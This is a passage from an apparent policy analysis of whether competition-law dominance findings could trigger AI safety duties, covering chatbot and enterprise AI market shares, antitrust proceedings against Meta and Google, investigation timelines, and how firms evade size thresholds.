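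Momentic's list also leaves out Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's other apps, and the large Chinese assistants. It captures little of Copilot, which people mostly use inside Windows and Office. ChatGPT's share would fall to 50 percent if the missing services had 1.4 billion monthly visits in total, and to 40 percent if they had about 4.4 billion.

Which developers a dominance test would catch also depends on the geographic market. In September ChatGPT had 62.6 percent of visits in Germany and 62.5 percent in France, but in Italy it had 43.5 percent and Gemini had 44.8 percent. Italy's index was about 3,960, nearly the same as the worldwide figure for October, even though no assistant had half of the Italian market.

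Most people use these assistants without paying, so the authority would have to imagine a small, lasting fall in quality instead of a price rise. OpenAI made a similar change when it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Huang reports that the number shown rose more than sevenfold between March and May. ChatGPT's monthly visits then rose by 483 million between May and October, which suggests that OpenAI can make its free service somewhat worse without losing its audience. But perhaps few users saw the advertisements, and OpenAI was improving its models at the same time.

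Alternatively, chatbots may belong in a wider market with search engines. ChatGPT's search feature can be a browser's default, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, so people can use it in place of Google for some purposes. In a market for finding information online, Google would probably be the dominant firm and OpenAI the challenger. The European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, but that decision concerned harmful content and did not define a market for competition purposes.

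### Models sold to businesses

Businesses buy subscriptions for their staff or pay, usually by the token, to connect their own software to a model. Ramp, a company that manages corporate cards and bills, can see which AI suppliers its American customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), reports that 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. A year earlier, 35.8 percent paid OpenAI and 14.3 percent paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic took the lead in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

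These percentages are not market shares. A firm that pays two suppliers counts for both, so squaring and adding the percentages would be meaningless. The Decoder also notes that Ramp's index leans toward the United States and counts paying firms, not how much they spend. The median firm pays $16.32 per employee per month for AI, while the median firm among the top 1 percent of spenders pays $10,200, or 625 times as much. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from firms in Ramp's data.

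Estimates of spending shares disagree about who leads. The venture-capital firm a16z surveyed chief information officers and put OpenAI at about 56 percent of spending, enough for the presumption of dominance. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 percent for OpenAI and 21 percent for Google, which gives a concentration index of 2,770 to 2,910 and no developer above half. Each investor has a stake in the developer it ranks first. The gap may come from differences in the companies surveyed rather than bias, but an authority could not rely on either estimate and would have to demand sales figures from the developers.

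### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that writes, tests and corrects software, often for hours without help. Coding is the main business use of AI. By Kharazian's count, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Menlo estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 54 percent of the coding market and OpenAI 21 percent. On those figures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least about 3,360, and EU law would presume Anthropic dominant.

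It is doubtful that coding is a market of its own. If one company controlled every coding agent and raised the price by 10 percent, a software firm could buy ordinary access to a general-purpose model and build its own agent on it. Developers of general-purpose models can also move into coding fairly quickly, and Kharazian credits good coding products for much of SpaceXAI's recent growth. But engineers might refuse to give up an agent that had learned their codebase and working habits. An authority would need evidence of how customers reacted to past changes in price or quality.

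The authority must also decide whose sales to count. Cursor, a coding tool, can run on models from several developers. If a customer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of it, the sale counts as $100 of coding-tool sales for Cursor and $60 of model sales for Anthropic. Adding the two figures would count the $60 twice.

### All general-purpose models together

An authority might instead put every general-purpose model in one market, because the same model can draft letters, answer customers and write software. No public source gives reliable market shares for that market. Google and Meta use their models in search, office software and advertising, so the models' value does not appear as separate sales. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may pay the developer nothing.

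Revenue shares for AI start-ups leave out Google, whose models compete for the same customers. Among start-ups, The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* puts those two companies far ahead. If they have 89 percent between them, the larger has at least 44.5 percent, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at least 3,960. S&P Global (2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with revenue running at $44 billion a year by mid-May.

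A developer's market share can vary widely depending on which total its sales are divided by. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four estimates of spending in 2025, from Menlo's $37 billion for generative AI in US businesses to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A developer with $15 billion of sales would have about 41 percent of the first total and 1 percent of the second. A careful authority would reject the second because it includes many products that no customer would treat as a substitute for a language model, but it could still be argued that the right total lies somewhere between the two.

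Another possible measure is tokens, which give more weight to cheap models than spending does. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which covers the summer of 2026, puts the most expensive OpenAI and Anthropic models at 45 percent of tokens. In October, when the group also included OpenAI's Astra, it accounted for 69.5 percent of spending. A supplier of cheap models could therefore have a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue.

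The table sets out how the result depends on the market and the measure.

| Market | Measure | Largest shares (percent) | HHI | Above 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistants, worldwide | Web visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT 56.6, Gemini 24.7, Claude 11.7 | 3,970 | OpenAI |
| Consumer assistants, worldwide | Users, May 2026 (EMARKETER) | ChatGPT 46.4, Gemini 27.7, Claude 10.3 | 3,030–3,270 | Nobody |
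| Consumer assistants, United States | Web visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT 62.9, Gemini 16.5, Claude 14.8 | 4,460 | OpenAI |
| Consumer assistants, Italy | Web visits, September 2026 (Momentic) | Gemini 44.8, ChatGPT 43.5, Claude 7.8 | 3,960 | Nobody |
| Models for businesses | Spending, survey (a16z) | OpenAI about 56 | At least 3,140 | OpenAI |
| Models for businesses | Spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | 2,770–2,910 | Nobody |
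| Coding | Spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 54, OpenAI 21 | At least 3,360 | Anthropic |
| AI start-ups only | Revenue (The Information) | Anthropic and OpenAI 89 together | At least 3,960 | Unknown |
| All general-purpose models | None available | – | – | Unknown |

A dominance trigger would therefore most likely cover OpenAI, because of ChatGPT. It might cover Anthropic if the authority treated coding as a separate market. Google is below 30 percent on every worldwide measure in the table, though an authority that defined markets nationally could find it near dominance in Italy. The test would miss SpaceXAI and DeepSeek in nearly every market, and Meta's share is hard to measure. A law that relied on this test could leave out most companies that train frontier models.

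### Using several models, and switching between them

Market shares overstate a developer's power if its customers can easily switch, and many businesses already have a second supplier. In Kharazian's October figures, 56.8 percent of firms paid for AI. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of all firms, or about half of those that buy AI, must have paid both. Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent of firms paid both in early 2026, up from 8 percent a year before.

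Kharazian offers two explanations that point to different legal results. Firms may be trying out a second supplier before choosing one. In that case the two products are substitutes, and each developer risks losing the customer. Or firms may keep both because engineers prefer one model and the sales team another. The products would then be partly complementary, and each developer might have considerable power over the teams that prefer its model. A high overlap is good evidence against lock-in only under the first explanation.

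Consumers can switch quickly too. In March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, people uninstalled the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate, and many seem to have moved to Claude. For five days Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's monthly web visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion in the 16 months to October 2026, so the protest had little visible effect on its overall use.

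Open-weight models limit prices, though few American businesses seem to rely on them. Ramp found that 6.4 percent of its AI-buying customers paid for routing platforms, which pass requests to many models, including open ones. Ramp considers this an upper estimate because the platforms also offer closed models, but the figure excludes firms that only run free models on their own machines. DeepSeek's main model costs about a third as much per output token as GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, so even a customer that never switched could cite the lower price when negotiating a contract.

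Prices for businesses have been falling. Ramp's average price per million tokens fell by 41 percent between March and the late summer of 2026, and Kharazian reports a further 21 percent fall in a single month in the autumn. Part of the decline comes from buyers choosing cheaper models, and computing costs have probably fallen too, so falling prices do not rule out market power. But they do make collective dominance hard to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic can easily monitor each other's published prices, and they charge exactly the same for their cheapest models. However, two firms quietly avoiding competition would have little reason to keep cutting prices, and SpaceXAI's growth suggests that they could not keep other competitors out.

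### Chips, distribution and ownership links

A new developer needs chips, data, skilled staff and a lot of money. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026) estimates that investors had put $98.7 billion into independent developers of general-purpose models by August 2025. Barnett reads this as a sign that capital is not a barrier to entry, but it could equally show how much capital entry takes. DeepSeek's low reported training cost does not clearly show that entry takes little capital, because later estimates that Barnett cites put its total development and infrastructure cost at about $500 million.

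New competitors do enter the market. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in one month, and S&P Global reports that smaller developers were also raising billions of dollars. But Kharazian attributes part of SpaceXAI's promise to its "immense compute advantage", which few entrants could match. The barriers seem to protect the leaders from ordinary start-ups but not from very rich companies.

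Distribution may be a more lasting advantage than chips. Google can put Gemini on Android phones and in its office software, and Huang credits this for much of Gemini's growth in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July 2026, while OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. OpenAI has no phone operating system, but in September the average visitor went to ChatGPT's website 12 times, compared with about 8.4 times for Gemini's. This habit of returning, along with users' saved conversations, could make ChatGPT's position more durable than its falling share suggests.

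Developers also depend on cloud companies that compete with them. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI from 2019 and was at first its only cloud supplier. In January 2025 the companies replaced that exclusivity with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. They dropped that right in October. By then OpenAI had also signed deals with Google Cloud and CoreWeave. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

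Market shares would change if an authority treated an investor and a developer as one firm. Adding Claude's web visits to Gemini's would give Google 36.4 percent of consumer assistants and raise the index from about 3,970 to 4,550. EU law treats companies as one firm when one controls the other, but a minority investment does not usually give control. In UK merger reviews, the CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it, and had earlier found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic.

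### What authorities have done

In its April 2026 review of the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission decided against any amendment, although many respondents to its consultation wanted the act to cover AI fully. Generative AI therefore did not become a new category of platform service. But the act already lists virtual assistants as a category, and the Commission said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. By June it was gathering user numbers.

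The act defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. A chatbot that can order a taxi through another company's app would probably qualify, but one that only writes essays might not. ChatGPT's search users alone exceed the act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU several times over. The act's other user threshold could be harder to meet, because OpenAI would need 10,000 developers a year to make their software available through the assistant. Even if OpenAI were designated under the act, that would not show it was dominant.

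The Commission could win its two main antitrust cases on AI without finding any company dominant in AI models, because both concern power that the firms hold in other markets. In December 2025 it began investigating a Meta policy that kept rival AI providers from reaching people through WhatsApp. Meta's alleged dominance is in messaging. In April 2026 the Commission sent Meta a second set of charges, on possible interim measures to restore the rivals' access. It is also investigating whether Google, whose power in this case comes from search, has treated publishers and rival AI developers unfairly by using online content for its own AI services.

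American authorities have approached Google in the same way. In September 2025 a federal court that had found Google to be a monopolist in search barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for several products, including the Gemini app. The court acted to stop Google from extending its power in search to AI, and did not find that Google already had a monopoly in AI. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Barnett notes that, as of the end of 2025, such inquiries had either stopped at an early stage or might still be open.

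When the UK's CMA decided in October 2025 that Google had strategic market status in search, it included AI Overviews and AI Mode, which generate answers within Google Search, but left out the Gemini assistant. The CMA said it would keep this under review as people's use of assistants developed. The regime therefore covered answers that Google's models write in those search features, but not answers they write in the Gemini assistant. On current shares, it would be difficult to designate Google for assistants alone. In September 2026, Gemini had 14.3 percent of UK web visits to the seven assistants, compared with 68.2 percent for ChatGPT.

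A safety law could avoid having to define AI markets by covering any AI developer that is dominant in any market. That would cover Google for search and perhaps Meta for messaging. But coverage would depend on products that have little to do with a model's abilities, and an AI laboratory with no other business would still be covered only if it were dominant in an AI market.

### Whether dominance in AI is assumed too readily

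Barnett compares competition authorities' treatment of AI to the "PreCrime" police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. In Barnett's view, authorities assume that digital markets end in lasting monopoly, though market leaders have often fallen suddenly. Nokia and BlackBerry lost the phone market to Apple's iPhone and Android, and Facebook has lost ground to TikTok among younger users. Barnett finds that AI chips, cloud computing, models and applications each have competing suppliers.

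Barnett mainly disputes the theory that a cloud company such as Microsoft could extend its power into AI models by investing in a developer, using an argument from Chicago-school economists. Suppose customers will pay at most $100 for computing and a model together, and competition keeps the model's price at $30. A cloud monopolist can already charge $70 for computing. If it also took over the model market and raised the model's price to $50, it would have to cut its cloud price to $50, so it would gain nothing from the second monopoly. Barnett accepts an important exception, where the monopolist uses its position to make entry harder for an equally efficient rival, as an American court found Microsoft had done to the browser company Netscape. But a partnership can hardly shut out rivals if the developer is free to use other clouds, as OpenAI now is.

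The opposing view has a long history in European policy. The Commission's review cites a report by its special advisers Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer, who argued that market power in digital markets is "sticky" because large platforms build ecosystems that newcomers struggle to challenge. AI shows signs of this. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower. OpenAI's strongest challengers are also large companies or backed by them. Google has Android and its own chips, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

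Barnett's evidence runs to the end of 2025, and later events support the argument better for businesses than for consumers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers within six months, which would be unlikely if OpenAI's lead were entrenched. Among consumer assistants, ChatGPT has kept its audience through a year in which its rivals grew rapidly, and it still gets more web visits than the other six combined.

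Barnett's conclusion is also about whether authorities should intervene, not whether a firm is dominant. Nokia could have been dominant for years before it was displaced, and a safety trigger would have covered it during those years. The examples of fallen leaders are more useful to a developer contesting its status. OpenAI could cite the General Court's Skype ruling on short-lived market shares and the 16.5-percentage-point fall in ChatGPT's share of web visits over a year. The authority could answer that ChatGPT had more than half of those visits in every month of that year.

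## Whether a dominance finding can keep pace with AI

Even if an authority could show today that OpenAI is dominant in consumer assistants, the finding would help a safety law only if the authority made it while OpenAI was still dominant.

### How long findings have taken

| Proceeding | Opened | Decision | Time to decision | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping (EU dominance case) | November 2010 | June 2017 | 6 years 7 months | September 2024, nearly 14 years after opening |
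| US search case against Google | October 2020 | August 2024 | 3 years 9 months | None yet; both sides have appealed |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | 4 years 11 months | None yet; the FTC has appealed |
| UK review of fixed telecoms networks | January 2020 | March 2021 | 14 months | – |
| UK strategic market status, Google search | January 2025 | October 2025 | 9 months | – |
| EU gatekeeper by numbers, ByteDance | July 2023 | September 2023 | 2 months | Upheld in July 2024, then appealed |
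| EU gatekeeper on the facts, AWS and Azure | November 2025 | Late 2026 | About a year | – |

The three slowest proceedings were all misconduct cases, so the authority had to prove an abuse as well as market power. In Google Shopping, the European Commission also spent years negotiating with Google over how its search results displayed rival shopping services. A safety trigger would require neither proof of abuse nor such negotiations. Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, applies the same test of significant market power as EU regulators, and it took 14 months from its main consultation to its decision. Those 14 months are probably a fairer guide to how long a finding of dominance takes on its own.

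But the table also makes the authorities look faster than they are, because it leaves out their preliminary inquiries. The US Department of Justice announced a review of large online platforms in July 2019, 15 months before it sued Google. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the economist Caffarra (2024) wrote that antitrust cases against large technology companies in Europe "have taken forever", and expected market power in AI to be hard to prove for some time.

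A slow dominance finding can still be useful. Google had more than 90 percent of general search in most European countries both when the Commission opened its case and when it reached a decision. Delay does the most harm in markets where the leader changes.

### FTC v. Meta

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of illegally keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had allowed both purchases. It argued that Meta had held a monopoly since 2011 in "personal social networking", a market that contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

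Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Meta in 2021 because the agency had not given enough facts to support its claim of a monopoly. The FTC's fuller complaint survived a second challenge in 2022. Boasberg let most of the case go to trial in 2024, heard more than six weeks of testimony in spring 2025, and ruled for Meta that November.

The result depended on the date for which the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly. The FTC had sued under a provision that allows an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Boasberg read the present tense literally. Monopoly power is one element of the offense, so the FTC had to show that Meta had monopoly power in 2025. Boasberg did not decide whether Meta had it in 2020.

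Social media changed a great deal during the case. By January 2025, content from friends accounted for only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of their time on the two apps watching videos, many of them from strangers and chosen by an algorithm, much as on TikTok. Boasberg's opinions of 2021 and 2022 had not mentioned TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. The trial evidence included what people did when an app was unavailable, such as during a 2021 outage of Meta's apps and after India banned TikTok. Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market.

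In that wider market, Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent. Boasberg preferred time to user numbers because many people use all of these free apps, so counting users makes the companies look more equal than they are. Without YouTube, Meta's share would have been 54 percent, down from 58 percent in 2022. Boasberg held that 54 percent would not have been enough either, partly because the share was falling. An EU authority could have presumed dominance at that share, so the same figures might have led to a different result in Europe.

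The FTC also argued that Meta had used its power to make its free apps worse by adding advertisements. Boasberg answered that the advertisements had become more relevant and the apps had gained new features. In Europe, fewer than 0.01 percent of users had chosen the ad-free versions that Meta has to offer for a monthly fee. An authority that cited advertisements in ChatGPT as evidence of market power would face the same objection.

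The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026, saying that Meta's market power had been "on full display for everyone to see in 2020", according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). In its opening brief in May, the FTC argued that no other court had required proof of a violation at the time of the decision, according to MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026). Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia supported the FTC in the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia* (2026). They want courts to judge liability on the facts when the case was filed and then choose a remedy that suits current conditions, because they say defendants otherwise have a reason to delay. Meta filed its response in August, and in October the FTC was still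 pressing the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

A win for the FTC would help antitrust enforcers more than it would help a safety regulator. Proof that a company had a monopoly in 2020 may justify undoing a purchase it made to protect that monopoly, but it is a poor reason to make the company test its AI models in 2026. A safety trigger has to identify the firms that are dominant now, so it would have to meet Boasberg's requirement whatever the appeals court decides about the FTC's statute.

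### Generative AI and the Google search remedies

In the US search case, the finding of monopoly still held despite the delay, but the remedies changed. The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. No rival had taken market share from Google by the time Mehta chose the remedies a year later.

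The liability trial took place in fall 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. No witness said generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in spring 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have looked up on Google, and AI was a central topic from the first witness on.

Mehta wrote in September 2025 that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". The government had asked him to force Google to sell the Chrome browser and possibly the Android operating system. Mehta refused both and said the plaintiffs had "overreached", Fortune (2025) reported. Google could still pay Apple and others to make it their default search engine, but not under exclusive contracts, and it had to share some search data with competitors. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) explains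 that the court preferred to give the market time because chatbots, though not close to replacing Google, might come to threaten it. Mehta offered to reconsider a ban on the payments if competition did not recover.

Brennan (2025), in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, argued that Google was exceptionally well placed to turn its search monopoly into dominance in generative AI. On this view, a new technology is a reason for stronger remedies, because it gives the existing monopolist another market to dominate.

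Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to keep the finding of monopoly but stop the payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the finding overturned and says it only competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The parties jointly requested oral argument as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are also arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies.

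This kind of delay would undermine safety duties less than it does competition remedies. Whether Google should sell Chrome depends on how much competition it faces, so Mehta had to account for changes in the market. But a new competitor's arrival doesn't weaken the case for requiring a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities.

### How quickly AI developers change places

Four American companies released eight major models between February 17 and November 24, 2025: xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. That is an average of one every 40 days. At that rate, about seven major models would appear during a nine-month investigation and about 45 during a case as long as FTC v. Meta. When the FTC filed that case, Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI's latest language model was GPT-3.

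Once an authority has found a developer dominant, the law can cover every model that developer releases afterward, so frequent releases do not in themselves defeat a dominance trigger. The trigger fails if the developer has lost its dominant position by the time the authority makes its finding.

Technical leads have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for most of 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in March 2024, a Gemini model took first place that August, Grok-3 did so in February 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it a month later.

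Customers move more slowly, but the leader in sales to businesses has changed within the time an ordinary investigation takes. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. An authority that opened a case against OpenAI in late 2023 and took two years would have been ready to decide just after OpenAI lost first place. Ramp's payment records show the same change of leader, though somewhat later.

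The market for consumer assistants has been steadier. ChatGPT has been the most popular assistant since its release in November 2022, even though its share of web visits has fallen. If an authority had needed two years to find OpenAI dominant in this market, it could have finished while ChatGPT was still the most popular.

### An investigation that finishes too late

Suppose an authority opens an investigation in January 2027 into developer A, which has 60 percent of a market. Developer B has 20 percent. Over the next two years A's share falls steadily to 30 percent and B's rises to 45 percent. Each company releases a major model every four months.

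A's market share falls by 1.25 percentage points a month. It falls to 50 percent in September 2027, after which EU law no longer presumes dominance, and to 40 percent in May 2028, after which dominance is generally unlikely. The authority decides in January 2029. By then, A and B have each released six models without the extra duties.

If the authority relies on its figures from 2027, it will put the duties on A, which has 30 percent of the market, and leave out B, which has 45 percent. If it uses current figures, it will have to drop the case against A and open another against B. A second investigation of the same length would end in January 2031.

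A nine-month investigation would do only slightly better. It would end in October 2027, when A would still have a share of about 49 percent and the authority could argue that it was dominant. A's share would stay above 40 percent for another seven months. If A had six months to comply, as gatekeepers do under the Digital Markets Act, the duties would apply for about one month of that time. In general, if a developer is dominant for L months, the investigation takes D months and the developer has C months to comply, the duties overlap with its dominance for at most L − D − C months. Here that is 16 − 9 − 6, or one month.

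The example assumes that A's position declines quickly. If it lasted four years, as ChatGPT's lead has, the nine-month investigation would leave 33 months of overlap.

### Making the finding faster

Presumptions save the most time. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission designated ByteDance about two months after the company reported its figures, and the duties applied while ByteDance challenged the decision in court. A safety law could likewise presume that any developer with half of a listed market is dominant, and put the burden of disproving it on the developer. Someone would still have to define the markets and collect the sales figures beforehand. The conditions for a presumption can also take years to meet. The Act presumes an entrenched position only after three financial years above its user thresholds, so an assistant that first passed them in 2025 could not meet that condition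 before the end of 2027.

Under EU competition law, the Commission can also act before a final decision by ordering interim measures, if it finds an infringement at first sight and competition faces serious and irreparable damage. It did so against the chipmaker Broadcom in October 2019, less than four months after opening the case, and provisionally found that Broadcom was dominant. That was the first such order in 18 years, which suggests that the conditions are hard to meet. A safety law could set easier conditions. For example, it could require a developer to publish a safety framework and report incidents as soon as an investigation opened, and add outside audits only after a final decision. The developer would lose little if the authority later cleared it.

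Deadlines seem to keep these decisions on schedule. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has nine months to decide on strategic market status and met that deadline for Google search. The Commission has about a year for a gatekeeper investigation on the facts, as Stan explains in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026), and it took about that long over AWS and Azure. Germany goes further and lets its competition authority put special rules on a large digital company without finding it dominant in any particular market, which Caffarra considers more promising for AI. Even so, the authority took seven months to designate Google and 21 to designate Apple.

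Fixed review dates would keep the list of dominant firms current, but the five-year interval usual in European telecoms and the UK's digital regime is too long for AI. OpenAI lost nearly half of its share of business spending in two years. Yearly reviews would suit AI better, though an authority that needs 14 months for one full market analysis can hardly complete one every year. Removing a firm can also be slow. Meta asked the European Commission in March 2024 to take Facebook Marketplace off its list, and the Commission did so in April 2025, after concluding that the service had fewer than 10,000 business users.

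Finally, an authority can assess where the market is going as well as where it stands. Telecoms regulators do this when they impose duties for the next five years, and it lets them act before a developing position becomes entrenched. The method depends on good forecasts. It suits cable networks because a rival network takes years to build and the regulator can see it coming. Forecasts about AI have a discouraging record. The witnesses in the search case did not foresee in 2023 how much chatbots would matter to search by 2025. An authority that looked at business spending on models in 2023 could reasonably, but wrongly, have predicted that OpenAI would keep its lead.

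### Other triggers go out of date too

Every trigger involves a delay between a developer meeting the test and bearing the duties, and another in revising the test when the technology changes. A dominance test does badly on the first and fairly well on the second.

| Trigger | Delay before a new leader bears the duties | How the test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Little or none | The Commission can change the EU number; US states need new legislation |
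| Revenue | Up to a year, because the law counts the previous calendar year | New legislation |
| Research spending | Up to a year, or none if planned spending counts | New legislation |
| User numbers (Digital Services Act) | More than 14 months for ChatGPT | New legislation, apart from adjustments for population |
| Dominance | Nine months to several years | A new market analysis |

The compute thresholds are old by the standards of AI. Three state laws still use the figure from President Biden's order of October 2023, and the EU figure had not changed by September 2026, more than a year after experts advised raising it. Even when the Commission acts to change the figure, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

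Legal categories also become outdated. The Digital Markets Act's list of services still leaves out generative AI, and the Commission reviews the act only every three years (Kirkwood, 2026, *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*).

So it would be unfair to reject a dominance test merely because an authority needs time to catch up with the market. But delay affects each test differently. An outdated compute threshold still covers the largest new models from the start, while an unfinished dominance investigation imposes duties on nobody. A revenue test can also miss a new leader, but for no more than a year, and the developer can work out when its duties will begin.

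When the leading companies change, an authority applying a dominance test can move the duties to the new leaders without new legislation, but it has to repeat the analysis for each company and each market. A legislature can change which developers are covered in a single step by raising or lowering a compute threshold.

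## How firms avoid each kind of threshold

A developer that knows where a threshold lies may try to stay below it. It can change what it does, for example by training a smaller model. It can carry on and report a lower number. Or it can report its figures honestly and argue in court that the law counts something else. Each response needs a different remedy. An audit can expose a false number but does nothing about a firm that really has become smaller. The best measurements of these responses come from laws outside AI that put thousands of firms under the same threshold.

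### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and sharing profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) looks for the effect of these duties in the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers.

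The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, following a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. There are more firms than expected from about 46 employees up to the threshold, and fewer than expected just above it. The line resumes at a lower level among larger firms.

In their model, a firm stays at 49 employees if that is more profitable than growing and bearing the duties:

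α f(49) − 49w > α f(n) − τwn − F.

Here α is the manager's ability, f(n) is the output of n workers, and w is the wage. The duties multiply labor costs by τ and add a fixed cost F, and n is the best size for a firm that accepts them. Even small costs can leave a gap in firm sizes. In an example with made-up values, no firm has between 50 and 59 employees when the duties add 1 percent to labor costs plus a fixed cost equal to 7 percent of one worker's wage.

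Garicano and colleagues estimated that the real duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

But much of the cluster may exist only on tax forms. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared each employer's declared headcount with one rebuilt from payroll records. The cluster at 49 disappeared in the payroll data. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms just above it were especially likely to leave out exactly enough employees to report 49 (one for a firm with 50, two for a firm with 51, and so on), which is hard to explain as careless counting.

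Firms risked little by putting a false headcount on the tax form, because it did not change their tax bill and inspectors gave it little attention. Errors in the payroll declarations could bring heavy fines, but the headcount on the tax form was often the only one a union could look up. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49, so many firms seem to have escaped the duty to have one by declaring a false number.

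Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data, which showed a less distinct jump at 50. Their cost estimate was similar because it depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms beyond the threshold. They also assume that firms above the threshold obey the law, which Askenazy and colleagues give good reason to doubt. The French case is therefore strong evidence that firms respond to a threshold, but weaker evidence that they stop growing because of it.

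A compute threshold has some of the features that made under-reporting easy in France. Developers calculate their own compute, the calculation leaves room for judgment, and outsiders can rarely check it. But only a few companies train models near the threshold, so a regulator could examine each one much more closely than French inspectors could examine tens of thousands of employers.

### Banks and listed companies

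American banks provide better evidence that firms change their conduct. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run yearly stress tests and limited the fees they could charge shops for debit-card payments. It added stricter capital and liquidity rules above $50 billion. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found that banks then clustered just below both thresholds. They had not done so before the act, and did not cluster below other round numbers such as $20 billion or $40 billion.

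Alvero and colleagues estimated from the size of the clusters that the duties cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets the equivalent of a 0.41 percent tax on profits, and those with more than $50 billion a further 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, this comes to $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers and much less than banks' own estimates. The clusters shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018. New ones then formed below the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds that regulators introduced in 2019, according to the Cleveland Fed (2026), although several banks still grew past them.

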